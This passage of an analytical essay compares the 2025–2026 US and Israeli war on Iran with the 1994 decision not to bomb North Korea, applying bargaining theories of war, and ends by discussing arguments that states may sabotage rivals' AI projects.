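Independent analysts were divided in the same way. David Albright's institute in Washington judged that the attacks had effectively destroyed Iran's enrichment program and that Iran would take a long time to recover its former capacity. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher in California, called the operation incomplete because it had left out some of the most important things, including the enriched uranium.

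Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of delay. Rebuilding plants with thousands of centrifuges takes years. A government that wanted only one or two bombs, and could reach its uranium enriched to 60 percent, would need just a few hundred centrifuges at a secret site. The short estimates depended on Iran still having the uranium and some spare machines, while the long ones depended more on the loss of the plants and scientists.

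In October 2026 Grossi said there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. That is some evidence for the longer estimates, at least for the known plants. But it doesn't rule out a small hidden plant, and a government at war and expecting more bombing would be unlikely to rebuild in the open.

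### The war of 2026

The June 2025 ceasefire did not resolve what would happen to Iran's uranium. Iran let inspectors into the undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. In September, the United Nations sanctions lifted under the 2015 agreement came back into force. Iran's currency collapsed in December, and in January 2026 its security forces killed thousands of protesters. Trump assembled the largest American force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

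Talks resumed on 6 February 2026. That month Iran told the IAEA that threats and attacks had made normal inspections impracticable, and Trump told Congress that Iran had restarted the nuclear program he had said was obliterated. The agency had found no evidence that Iran was making a weapon. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, pressed Trump for a joint attack aimed at Iran's leaders. Trump ordered the attack on 27 February, while the talks were still open.

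The first strikes, on 28 February, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump and Netanyahu called on Iranians to overthrow their government. The aims went far beyond the nuclear program, which had already lost its main plants. Reports differ on how much of the nuclear program the second campaign hit. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the United States and Israel attacked nuclear sites again, and they bombed Natanz in the first days. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* reports no major strikes on such sites since June 2025. The two reports could both be right if the later strikes were small.

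Iran retaliated much harder than it had eight months earlier. Within hours it was firing missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at cities and oil facilities in the Gulf states. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil. On 12 March Iran issued the first message from Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, who vowed to keep the strait shut, as Michigan Public's *Iran says its new leader made his 1st address* (2026) reported.

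The difference between the two responses fits what American officials feared about North Korea in 1994. In June 2025 Iran's leaders could believe that the Americans would stop after one raid, and they responded symbolically. In February 2026 the attackers had killed the head of state and announced that they wanted the government gone, so Iran's leaders had little to gain by holding back. Two episodes do not prove a general rule, and Iran's leaders may also have regretted their mild response in 2025.

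### The June agreement and its collapse

Pakistan mediated a ceasefire that began on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed within days, and on 13 April the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war.

American officials read the draft aloud to journalists. *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (WPLG, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists the main terms. Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium, the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently, and the strait would reopen while nuclear talks went on. Diluting highly enriched uranium, by mixing it with natural or depleted uranium, goes further than the 1994 freeze because Iran would have to repeat much of the enrichment to get back to 60 percent. The United States could reverse the sanctions waivers as easily as it could stop the fuel oil shipments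 under the Agreed Framework.

The two sides immediately disagreed about inspections. Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let inspectors in, and two days later IAEA chief Grossi said the deal gave them access, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

The agreement collapsed over shipping before any uranium was diluted. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) attributes the collapse to conflicting positions on the strait, over which Iran claimed control. In early July Iran attacked commercial ships and the United States resumed bombing. The United States reimposed its blockade on 14 July. Abdalla's *Stalemate on the strait as deadline for US-Iran agreement expires* (2026) reports that the deadline passed on 16 August, sixty days after the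 signing, with the two governments at an impasse. By the end of August Trump had lost interest in reviving the deal on its original terms.

In early December 2026 the war was unfinished but much less intense than in March. Trump told reporters on 1 December, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer." The same day Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, Iran's chief negotiator, threatened to stop all oil exports from the Persian Gulf unless the Americans lifted the blockade, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. Three days later Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes on Iran once Israel had a new government. The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 280* reported that Netanyahu had lost his majority in an election.

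### The missing uranium

Nobody outside Iran has checked the enriched uranium since June 2025. Veja reports that Grossi believes about 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 percent survived in deep tunnels near Isfahan, which would be enough for four or five bombs. He believes there is more at Natanz, where Iran has dug a new fortified site that Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. He infers this from the agency's old records and from satellite images.

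In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that the agency had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months. According to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, their statement added that inspectors had worked only at the Bushehr power station since February. They had no access to a fourth enrichment site at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but they had never verified. The agency could no longer conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons. In September the board had reported Iran to the Security Council, as it had North Korea in 1993.

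Iran's answer also resembles North Korea's. Kazem Gharibabadi, the deputy foreign minister, said on 15 November that inspectors could not visit the damaged plants until the war had ended for good on Iran's terms. He suggested that the agency probably wanted to find out how well the American weapons had worked. Iran, Russia and China told the board that full inspections required an end to attacks and credible guarantees against new ones. Iran has a better case than North Korea had in 1993, because the United States and Israel have bombed its sites. An inspector's report on the tunnels would help them aim new strikes, but a government hiding uranium for a weapon would make the same argument.

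Bombing Iran raised a difficulty that planners in 1994 did not face, because Iran's nuclear material is much easier to move. North Korea's 8,000 used fuel rods were so radioactive that moving them required special casks and trucks. Enriched uranium gives off little radiation, and Iran's entire stock of 60 percent enriched uranium fits in a few dozen small cylinders. Collapsed tunnel entrances may still prevent Iran from moving it. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told senators in 2025 that the United States had not used its heaviest bombs on the Isfahan tunnels because they were too deep.

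### Costs and forecasts

The second war was several times deadlier than the first, and it drew in countries that the first had barely touched.

| | June 2025 | Since 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Killed in Iran | 1,060 to 1,190 | 3,375 to 7,650 |
| Killed in Israel | 28 | 73 |
| US military deaths | 0 | 23 |
| Killed in the six Arab Gulf states | 0 | About 75 |
| Killed in Lebanon | 0 | Up to about 4,400 |
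| Strait of Hormuz | Open | Closed or contested |
| Iran's supreme leader | Survived | Killed, succeeded by his son |

The range for Iran reflects different counts and cut-off dates. On the first day, an American missile strike on a school in the southern town of Minab killed 156 people, 120 of them children. The deaths in Lebanon come mostly from the renewed war between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement that Iran supports.

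American losses were small by comparison. *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23* (Frank, 2026) gives the Pentagon's count of 23 dead at the end of October. Enemy fire had killed 11 of them and wounded 865 others, and six had died in the crash of a refueling aircraft. More than half of the wounded were hurt after 7 July, when the June agreement was already failing. The 888 dead and wounded over eight months are less than 2 percent of the 52,000 American casualties that the Pentagon reportedly expected in the first 90 days of a Korean war.

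The gap in cost is narrower. The Pentagon put its spending on the Iran war at $48.3 billion by November 2026. It had reportedly expected a Korean war to cost $61 billion in 1994 dollars, which would be well over $100 billion after three decades of inflation.

Most of the economic damage fell outside the fighting. Iran closed the strait within days, causing the largest oil market disruption ever. It had threatened to do so for decades, but many analysts had doubted that it would, because its own oil leaves the same way. By November the Gulf producers were exporting about 13 million barrels a day, roughly 80 percent of the pre-war level, according to IBTimes UK. About two-thirds of that passed through the strait in convoys protected by the United States. In Iran, consumer prices in October were 88.7 percent higher than a year earlier.

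The gloomy forecasts of 2025 were wrong about Israeli deaths, but warnings about the Gulf proved right in 2026. Qatar had said before the war that an escalation could severely harm the region, and Iranian attacks soon forced Qatar to shut down its main gas complex. Some hoped that bombing would bring down the Iranian government, but so far it has not. Iran had a new supreme leader within two weeks of Khamenei's death, and on 1 December Trump said that he was not seeking regime change, though a change of leadership would be "fine."

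### How the conditions differed from Korea

Distance protected Israel, which is about 1,000 kilometers from Iran at the nearest point. Iran could reach Israeli cities only with long-range missiles and drones, and Israel and the United States shot most of these down. North Korea, by contrast, could have shelled Seoul from guns near the city, and nothing in 1994 could have intercepted the shells.

Iran's allies were also weaker than at any time in decades. In 2024 Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader and many of its commanders, and that December rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, Iran's partner in Syria. Hezbollah, with its rockets on Israel's border, had been Iran's nearest equivalent to the artillery north of Seoul. It stayed out of the war in June 2025 and attacked in March 2026, but with much less firepower than it once had. North Korea had also lost its main protector by 1994, but that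 mattered less to its ability to retaliate, because its own army operated the artillery.

Israel, the ally most exposed to Iranian retaliation, was also the most eager for war. It attacked first in 2025 and lobbied for the joint campaign in 2026, whereas South Korea's president had begged Washington not to attack North Korea in 1994. 38 North attributes the contrast to history as well as geography. Israeli leaders since 1981 have held that no enemy in the region may acquire a nuclear weapon, a policy rooted in the memory of the Holocaust and broadly supported by the public. The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 made Israelis even less willing to let a threat grow. South Koreans in 1994 remembered a war that had ruined their country, and many expected to reunite with the North one day.

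This account leaves out the Gulf states, which were closer to Iran than Israel was and did not want the war. Saudi Arabia had closed its airspace to the attacking aircraft, and Iran bombed it anyway. The United States attacked despite the reluctance of allies exposed to retaliation, which it had not done in Korea in 1994. But it needed much less from the Gulf states, which lent bases, than it would have needed from South Korea, whose army would have had to do most of the fighting in a Korean war.

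In one respect, North Korea was an easier target than Iran. The Yongbyon facilities stood above ground in one complex, and in 1994 the location of their fuel was known. By 2025 Iran had moved its most important work under mountains, partly because it had seen the bombing of Iraq's reactor.

### Two opposite lessons

Some conclude from the two cases that force was right for Iran and that the 1994 agreement let North Korea arm. The essay in 38 North makes a version of this argument. It blames North Korea's arsenal on Seoul's refusal to risk a war, and contends that Israel's willingness to accept the losses of war stopped Iraq, Syria and Iran from getting nuclear weapons. The outcomes so far support the argument, because North Korea has dozens of bombs and Iran has none.

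The timing complicates this comparison. North Korea reprocessed its fuel rods only after the Agreed Framework had collapsed, and Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium likewise dates from after Washington abandoned the 2015 agreement. Inspectors could account for Iran's declared uranium while that agreement was in force, but after two wars they cannot say where the most dangerous part of it is. The essay leaves open whether Israel has prevented an Iranian bomb or only delayed one. Eighteen months is a short time to judge, given that North Korea did not test a weapon until almost four years after the freeze ended.

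The opposite conclusion is that the United States bombed a country because it did not have nuclear weapons, and that other governments will notice. Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson, drew this conclusion in a speech to North Korea's parliament on 23 March 2026. He said that current events showed "the legitimacy of our nation's strategic choice" to reject its enemies' "sweet talk" and keep its arsenal for good, according to excerpts in The Telegraph India's *Kim Jong un cites US Iran war*. He did not name Iran, but he spoke of American "acts of terror and aggression" around the world. The Herald (2026) also quoted him as telling the deputies that today's world "clearly teaches what the true guarantee of a state's existence and peace is." South Korean analysts took this as a reference to the war.

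Kim's words are good evidence of how he justifies the arsenal but weak evidence that the war changed his mind. North Korea had tested its first bomb twenty years earlier, and Kim said he decided to expand the arsenal faster after his talks with Trump failed in 2019. North Korean officials had already drawn the same lesson from the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2011 fall of Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up his weapons program.

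Governments without a bomb matter more for this argument, and to them Iran's case makes a finished weapon look more valuable and the attempt to build one look more dangerous. Iran stayed just short of a weapon for years, which alarmed its enemies and gave it nothing to deter them with. Another government might decide to build a weapon faster and hide the work better, or never to start. Iran's own choice will be better evidence of how such governments respond than Kim's speeches are. Mojtaba Khamenei has not publicly abandoned his father's religious ruling against nuclear weapons.

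The attacks may also have made bargains harder to reach. Israel attacked during negotiations in 2025, and both countries did so in 2026. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in December that the other side had broken its commitments "whenever negotiations were underway." A government that has watched this will want more than a promise before it gives up something it cannot quickly get back. North Korea is no longer offering to give up anything. In June 2026, at a meeting of his party's Central Committee, Kim again called for expanding the nuclear forces. The News International's *Kim Jong Un defends North Korea’s nuclear status* (2026) reported that he was aiming for talks on arms reduction rather than disarmament, which would treat North Korea as a nuclear power.

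## Why the United States bargained in 1994

Most wars end in a settlement that both sides would have done better to reach without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that the central puzzle of war is why states fight despite this waste. His answer and the work other political scientists built on it help explain why Washington made a deal with North Korea.

### Why a deal usually exists

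Suppose two states disagree over something worth 100, and the stronger would win a war 70 percent of the time. The war would cost the stronger state 10 and the weaker one 20. Fighting is then worth 70 − 10 = 60 to the stronger and 30 − 20 = 10 to the weaker. Both prefer any division that gives the stronger state between 60 and 90 to war. That range of 30 equals their combined costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

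Fearon thought rational governments could still end up fighting for two main reasons, one of which is that they may misjudge each other. Each knows its own strength and resolve best and gains by exaggerating them. American officials faced this problem in 1994, when they could not tell whether North Korea would really go to war over sanctions, because it would have made the same threats if it were bluffing.

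Two governments may also judge each other correctly and still be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon called this a commitment problem and traced preventive war to it. A weaker state that is about to grow stronger can promise to keep the present division, but once it is stronger it will want more, and no court can enforce the promise. Its rival, the declining state, may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. In Fearon's model neither government is greedy, and the declining state may fight even if it does not fear an attack, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later.

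Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* how large a shift in power must be for the declining government to prefer war. Suppose a war would destroy a share d of the disputed value, and the weaker state's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both governments care enough about the future, the declining one prefers war when Δ(1 − d) > d. If a war would destroy a fifth of the value, the weaker state's chance of winning must be about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If a war would destroy half, the rise would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

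The shift in power must also be fast for bargaining to fail. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can buy off its rival with concessions as it grows stronger. Powell found that bargaining fails when the shift in power between one round and the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

By this reasoning, a war to stop North Korea's program was a poor choice because it would have destroyed much of South Korea to prevent a real but limited shift in power. Five or six bombs would have made North Korea far more dangerous to invade or threaten, but would not have enabled it to defeat the United States. Washington was also unsure how big the shift would be, since its intelligence agencies disagreed about whether North Korea already had a bomb. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a later modeling paper, finds that the standard models predict too much war because they assume governments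 know how power will change.

### How a freeze answers the commitment problem

Fearon noted that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting the sources of its own strength. The Agreed Framework worked roughly this way. North Korea stopped making plutonium, and inspectors could check that it had stopped, so Washington did not have to rely on a promise about how a nuclear-armed North Korea would behave. The weakness was that North Korea could start making it again.

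The United States had a commitment problem too. In Fearon's model, the declining state has no reason to fight now if it can commit itself to fighting later rather than giving in to larger demands. In 1994 Perry and his colleagues had resolved to stop North Korea from reprocessing, even at the risk of war, but they could not bind their successors, who did not attack when North Korea reprocessed the fuel rods in 2003.

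In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) applied the theory to governments that deliberately build up their power. They found that if a rival can see the buildup clearly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace lasts. The threat is believable only if the shift in power would be large relative to the cost of the war. If a government can hide the buildup, it may try to present its rival with a finished weapon, and a rival that fears this may attack without proof.

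North Korea's handling of its fuel rods fits the view that the threat of attack restrained it. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor in full view but did not reprocess the rods, the step most likely to bring an attack. It reprocessed them in 2003, after it had expelled the inspectors and while American forces were busy in Iraq. But the threat of attack was not the only difference, because North Korea received oil and a promise of reactors under the 1994 agreement and had just lost the oil when it reprocessed the rods.

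### The choice in numbers

Powell's model treats war as a fight to the finish, in which the winner takes everything. The Yongbyon strike was supposed to be much smaller, with some risk that a full war would follow. A simple formula suits that choice better:

- Value of a strike = sB − rW − c
- Value of a deal = fB − k

Here B is the benefit of stopping the program and s is the chance that the strike stops it. The chance of a full war is r, the cost of that war is W, and the strike itself costs c. The chance that the deal holds is f, and its price is k. The strike is the better choice only if

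r < ((s − f)B − c + k) / W

These numbers are invented, and no official is known to have made such a calculation in 1994. If B = 100, s = 0.6, W = 300, c = 5, f = 0.5 and k = 5, a deal is worth 45 and a strike is worth 55 − 300r. A strike is therefore better only if r, the risk of full war, is below about 3 percent. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the starting case | A strike is better if the risk of full war is below |
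|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| The deal is less likely to hold (f = 0.2) | 13% |
| No deal is on offer, so the alternative is to do nothing | 18% |
| Retaliation would do much less damage (W = 50) | 20% |
| The strike is less likely to work (s = 0.4) | It is never better |
| A quarrel with an ally raises the strike's own cost (c = 15) | It is never better |

Critics of the 1994 deal mostly argued that North Korea would not keep it. Richard Perle, the Pentagon adviser, told Frontline's *Examining the Lessons of the 1994 U.S.-North Korea Deal* that some regimes cannot be trusted with any agreement and that North Korea looked like one of them. Such doubts were reasonable but did little to justify a strike. Even if the deal had only a one-in-five chance of holding, the risk of war would have had to be below 13 percent for a strike to be the better choice. Defense Secretary William Perry thought that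 a war was "quite likely."

If "quite likely" means 50 percent, a strike beats the starting deal only if W is below 20, meaning that the government considers a second Korean war less than a fifth as bad as a North Korean bomb. Even with no deal on offer, W would have to be below 110. Ashton Carter, who was more open to a strike than Perry, hoped to lower r by warning Pyongyang beforehand that retaliation would end the regime.

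The allies expected to win a war, and victory would also have ended the nuclear program. The formula omits that benefit, but including it raises the starting threshold only from 3.3 to 3.8 percent. The formula also doesn't account for time. The Agreed Framework held for eight years, and Carter thought a strike would set the program back "many years," so a fair comparison has to judge both over the same period.

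Another reason to try a deal first is that a strike remains possible if the deal fails, while a deal is much harder to reach after a strike. As the events of 2003 showed, however, a strike becomes less useful as the target moves or hides its material.

The value of B is the hardest to agree on. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, advises governments to weigh their certainty that the enemy will attack against the advantage of striking first. In 1994 officials were fairly sure that North Korea wanted a bomb but much less sure what it would do with one. Robert Johnson's low estimate of the Chinese threat had settled a similar argument in 1964.

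### Testing the explanations

Six explanations for the American choice to bargain are worth testing: the destruction a war would cause, South Korea's refusal to support a strike, the limits on what a strike could destroy, the availability of a deal, a belief that North Korea would soon collapse, and competing domestic priorities. Comparing 1994 with the other cases helps to distinguish among them.

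| Case | Expected retaliation | Front-line ally or state | What a strike could reach | Was a deal possible? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | Probably against Taiwan | Taiwan wanted an attack | Two known plants, for a delay of a few years | No offer | No strike |
| Iraq, 1981 | Slight | Israel attacked | The reactor | Israel sought none | Strike |
| North Korea, 1994 | Very heavy, against Seoul | South Korea refused | All the known plants, but not plutonium already separated | Yes, a freeze | Deal |
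| North Korea, 2003 | Very heavy, against Seoul | South Korea refused | The known plants, but not the enrichment program | North Korea wanted one, but Washington refused its terms | Neither |
| Syria, 2007 | Serious, but Israel reduced the risk by staying silent | Israel attacked | The reactor | Bush proposed inspections | Strike |
| Iran, 2025 | Heavy, by missile | Israel attacked | Enrichment plants, but not the enriched uranium | Talks were under way | Strike |
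| Iran, 2026 | Heavy, including against the Gulf states | Israel pressed for war, and the Gulf states did not want it | Little beyond what the 2025 strikes had hit | Talks were under way | War |

Seven cases are too few to prove much, especially since Israel carried out most of the attacks. They also don't explain why the United States did not bomb Yongbyon in 1994, or why it then paid for a freeze instead of relying on sanctions or doing nothing.

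#### The cost of war

The danger of war explains the most. Officials expected far heavier losses in Korea than in any of the other cases, and they held back both times. Israel attacked Iraq when it had little to fear, and it kept quiet about its strike in Syria to make retaliation less likely. China fits this explanation less well, because American planners feared a wider war but also thought the Chinese bomb did not justify going to war.

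Iran is the hardest case for this explanation. Israel attacked in 2025 despite forecasts of heavy losses, and in 2026 the United States joined a war that closed the Strait of Hormuz. But many analysts had doubted that Iran would close the strait, and the attackers had missile defenses, while South Korea in 1994 had no comparable defense against artillery shells.

Scholars disagree about how far the danger to Seoul protected North Korea. Debs and Monteiro, in *Nuclear Politics*, argue that a government can get the bomb if its own strength or a powerful ally deters a preventive strike in the meantime. They think North Korea deterred one with its conventional weapons. Miller and Narang (2018), in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, object that Iraq and Iran could also hit American allies, in some cases with chemical weapons, and neither got a bomb. They also call the argument almost circular,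 because it infers from the lack of an American attack that the United States was deterred, even though it had seriously considered attacking.

The deterrence explanation is not circular, because the evidence of fear includes Perry, Gallucci and Ashton Carter's own descriptions of their fear of a war, not just the absence of an attack. They also considered a strike, but a government can draw up a plan and then be deterred from using it. Miller and Narang are right that an ability to retaliate does not always protect a nuclear program. How much damage retaliation would do also matters, and Iran could do less to Israel than North Korea could to Seoul.

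#### South Korea's refusal

South Korea's refusal comes second, partly because it is hard to separate from the harm a war would have caused. Robert Kelly, a political scientist in South Korea, argues in 19FortyFive's *Why America Is Bombing Iran But Never Bombed North Korea* (2026) that allies who would suffer in a preventive war hold an informal veto over it, though Washington will never admit this. He thinks the United States had a better chance to strike North Korea in 1994 than in 2003 or 2017, and that Seoul's reluctance was the real obstacle.

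Washington started the war on Iran against the wishes of the Gulf states. Kelly counts them among the war's supporters, which may be accurate for the period after Iran had bombed them. An ally's objection therefore carries more weight when the attacker needs that ally's army, as the United States would have needed South Korea's.

Israel also held back from a strike because of an ally's opinion. It decided not to pre-empt Egypt in October 1973 because its prime minister, Golda Meir, feared losing American support. The RAND study notes that political drawbacks can outweigh large military advantages, as they did in that case.

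Still, Kim Young-sam's protest probably did not decide the matter in June 1994, since there seems to have been no strike order for him to stop. Even if he had approved of a strike, Washington would most likely have pursued sanctions and then accepted the freeze that Kim Il Sung offered. Kim Young-sam's refusal would have mattered much more if North Korea had begun reprocessing.

#### The available deal

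The availability of a deal explains why the United States gave North Korea benefits in exchange for a nuclear freeze in 1994, but it does little to explain why governments refrain from bombing. The United States did not bomb China in 1964 or North Korea in 2003, though no deal was available in either case, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran while talks were open. *Preventing North Korea's Nuclear Breakout* (Litwak 2017) reduces the choices to three: deter the country once it has the bomb, bomb it, or negotiate. Sanctions might have been a fourth, but China opposed them in 1993 and again in the spring of 1994.

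The deal also cost little, so with the invented numbers it beats doing nothing if it has more than a 5 percent chance of holding. Thomas Hubbard, one of its negotiators, told Frontline in 2003 that it was the best deal available at the time, though he also called it a failure because North Korea had not given up its weapons program. He thought that without it North Korea might have built as many as 100 warheads by then. That is well over twice what the existing reactor, the 50-megawatt reactor and the stored rods could have supplied by the earlier estimates, so he was probably assuming that the largest unfinished reactor would also have run.

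Miller and Narang credit the deal to a combination of the military threat, Jimmy Carter's visit and the offer of benefits. They cite Van Jackson's finding that North Korea took the threat seriously because of the allied exercises and the recent war with Iraq. Defectors said that Kim Jong Il, who then ran the armed forces, spent much of March 1993 in a bunker. Yet North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT that same month and later unloaded its reactor. The threat probably made a deal more urgent, but Miller and Narang conclude that North Korea accepted limits only when it was offered something substantial in return.

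Perle also complained that Washington should have used the years of the freeze to prepare for its failure, for instance by changing how American forces were deployed in Korea. The criticism is fair, because a reversible freeze mainly gives a government time, and its value depends on how the government uses that time.

#### The strike's limited reach

The strike's limited reach mattered less than it might seem, because such limits do not stop a government that is otherwise determined to attack. Ashton Carter's planners expected to destroy the known plants, and Israel and the United States later attacked Iran with far worse prospects.

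Reach affects s in the formula. It can be decisive when a deal is on offer, because if s falls to 0.4 and the deal has an even chance of holding, bombing is worse even with no risk of war. Unloading the reactor lowered s, so reach was a secondary explanation in early 1994, a stronger one by June and stronger still in 2003. Miller and Narang suggest that by 2003 Washington held back partly because it feared that North Korea already had enough plutonium for several bombs.

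#### The expected collapse

A belief that North Korea would soon collapse may have made the deal easier to accept. If the regime fell before the reactors were finished, the freeze would need to last only a few years and the partners would avoid most of the cost. Some officials reportedly reasoned this way in 1994. In the formula, the belief raises f and lowers k.

But expecting North Korea to collapse can also justify the opposite policy. Litwak writes that George W. Bush's administration abandoned the Agreed Framework on the assumption that Kim Jong Il's regime was "teetering." Republican critics in the 1990s also wanted to bring the regime down through economic pressure instead of paying it. Perry told Frontline that this would have been reasonable if it had any chance of working, but that he and most of the Korean officials he consulted were convinced it had none. Some people who expected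 a collapse favored keeping the deal and others favored ending it, so the belief cannot explain much about the choice.

#### Priorities at home

Competing priorities at home are the weakest explanation. Clinton was trying to pass a health-care law that summer, and the deaths of 18 American soldiers in Somalia in October 1993 had made Congress wary of foreign fighting. Both may have made him more cautious. But the surviving papers and his officials' recollections are about a possible war in Korea, and no participant has said that health care or Somalia decided the issue. Kelly points out that in 1994, unlike 2003, the United States had no other war to distract it.

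The deal was also bad for Clinton politically, as Republicans accused him of appeasement. But domestic politics did not push him toward a strike. "Almost nobody was in favor of starting Korean War II," Perry said of the deal's opponents. Elections are a poor predictor of what presidents did in the other cases too. Lyndon Johnson let China test its bomb three weeks before a presidential election, while Trump went to war with Iran in a year of congressional elections.

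### Does the front-line ally decide?

A 38 North essay attributes the US decision to bargain mainly to South Korea's refusal to bear the costs of war. It argues that a front-line state's willingness to bear those costs is decisive and matters more than Washington's readiness to use force.

Israel and South Korea do differ, and the essay is right that accounts centered on Washington tend to treat Seoul as a bystander. It also acknowledges that success requires public support for an attack, an ally that will keep supplying weapons and diplomatic cover, and intelligence good enough to show when the rival is close to a bomb. Israel had all three in its campaign against Iran, but no state can secure them entirely by itself.

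The most serious objection is that Israel's distance from its enemies makes a strike easier to order. The essay accepts this but argues that such circumstances influence leaders without determining their choices. As evidence, it cites Kim Young-sam's later regret, which it takes as proof that he could have found the resolve to strike in 1994.

Kim's regret shows that he later wished for a different outcome, but not that he would have accepted the deaths needed to get it.

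The other difficulty is that a state's willingness to attack depends on the losses it expects. The raids on Iraq and Syria show only that Israel would attack when it expected few losses or could reduce them. The attacks on Iran are a better test of how much loss it would accept. Israel showed resolve there, because it attacked before it knew that the forecasts were too pessimistic. But even in those forecasts, Israel did not face an enemy with artillery in range of its capital, as South Korea did.

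Under the formula, if South Korea had been so determined that it counted the war as only half as bad (W = 150 instead of 300), the threshold for a strike would have doubled to about 7 percent, still far below the risk that Perry had in mind. Determination changes the decision when the expected damage is moderate, as it was in Iran, but in Korea it would have had to be extraordinary to do so.

To show that willingness matters more than geography, the essay would need an example of a front-line ally that expected losses like Seoul's and accepted them. Taiwan came closest in 1964, when it wanted an attack that might have led Chinese forces to attack it in return, but Washington refused.

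## The argument that states will attack a rival's AI program

In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea, a much weaker country, to keep it from getting a weapon that Americans had possessed for half a century. Some writers on AI now expect great powers to consider attacking each other's AI projects. The best-known version of this argument appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang released in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

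Their argument rests on four claims:

- A large enough lead in AI could give one state lasting dominance over the others.
- Rival governments will see such a lead coming.
- Those rivals could sabotage the leading project fairly easily, through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centers.
- Since every government knows this, the threat of sabotage will deter all of them from trying to dominate.

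*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for a standoff in which any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI is met with sabotage by its rivals. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

If the leading state kept control of a superintelligence, it could use the system against its rivals, and if it lost control, the system itself would threaten them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that a rival would have reason to act in either case.

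They do not call for attacks. They predict that states would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and they want to make those threats stable enough that nobody carries them out. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the threat alone could be enough to stop a dangerous project if governments agree on clear rules for escalation, are open about their AI infrastructure and build data centers away from cities. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) also defends the proposal against its critics as a way to turn an impulse toward sabotage into deterrence. But a threat deters only if the other side believes it, so under the proposal governments would still have to prepare for the attacks it is meant to prevent.

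Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that someone can believe China would sabotage an American superintelligence project and still think that sabotage is a terrible way to manage the technology. Much of the early criticism treated the prediction and the recommendation as one claim.

### RAND's conditions for an attack

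The most systematic study of the motive is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, May 2025). Burdette and Demelash asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, could lead to war. They set technical questions aside and asked what governments would do if rapid progress toward AGI continued.

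RAND later published a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted its main findings in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark 2025). As he reports them, the pressure to attack depends on the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes both war and excessive demands from a stronger rival. Fearon identified the fear of such demands in declining states.

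The risk of an attack is highest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to attack.

North Korea's program in 1994 met only some of these conditions. Officials thought a strike would destroy the known plants, but they feared a ruinous war and expected only a limited shift in power. AGI could bring a much larger shift, and by Powell's reasoning a government will accept a more destructive war to prevent a larger shift. The RAND study warns, however, that leaders who expect to end up at the mercy of a deadly enemy "might roll the iron dice" only if they believe they can avoid a general war that would be just as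 fatal.

Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to act. Burdette and Demelash also found that a state was more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's.

Uncertainty about what AGI will do complicates all of these estimates. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a reposted summary of another RAND study, concludes that this uncertainty could make the pressure to attack especially strong. But uncertainty could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing they cannot judge. It had this effect in 1964, when American officials decided that the uncertain consequences of a Chinese bomb did not justify an unprovoked attack.

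### Whether a lead would be decisive

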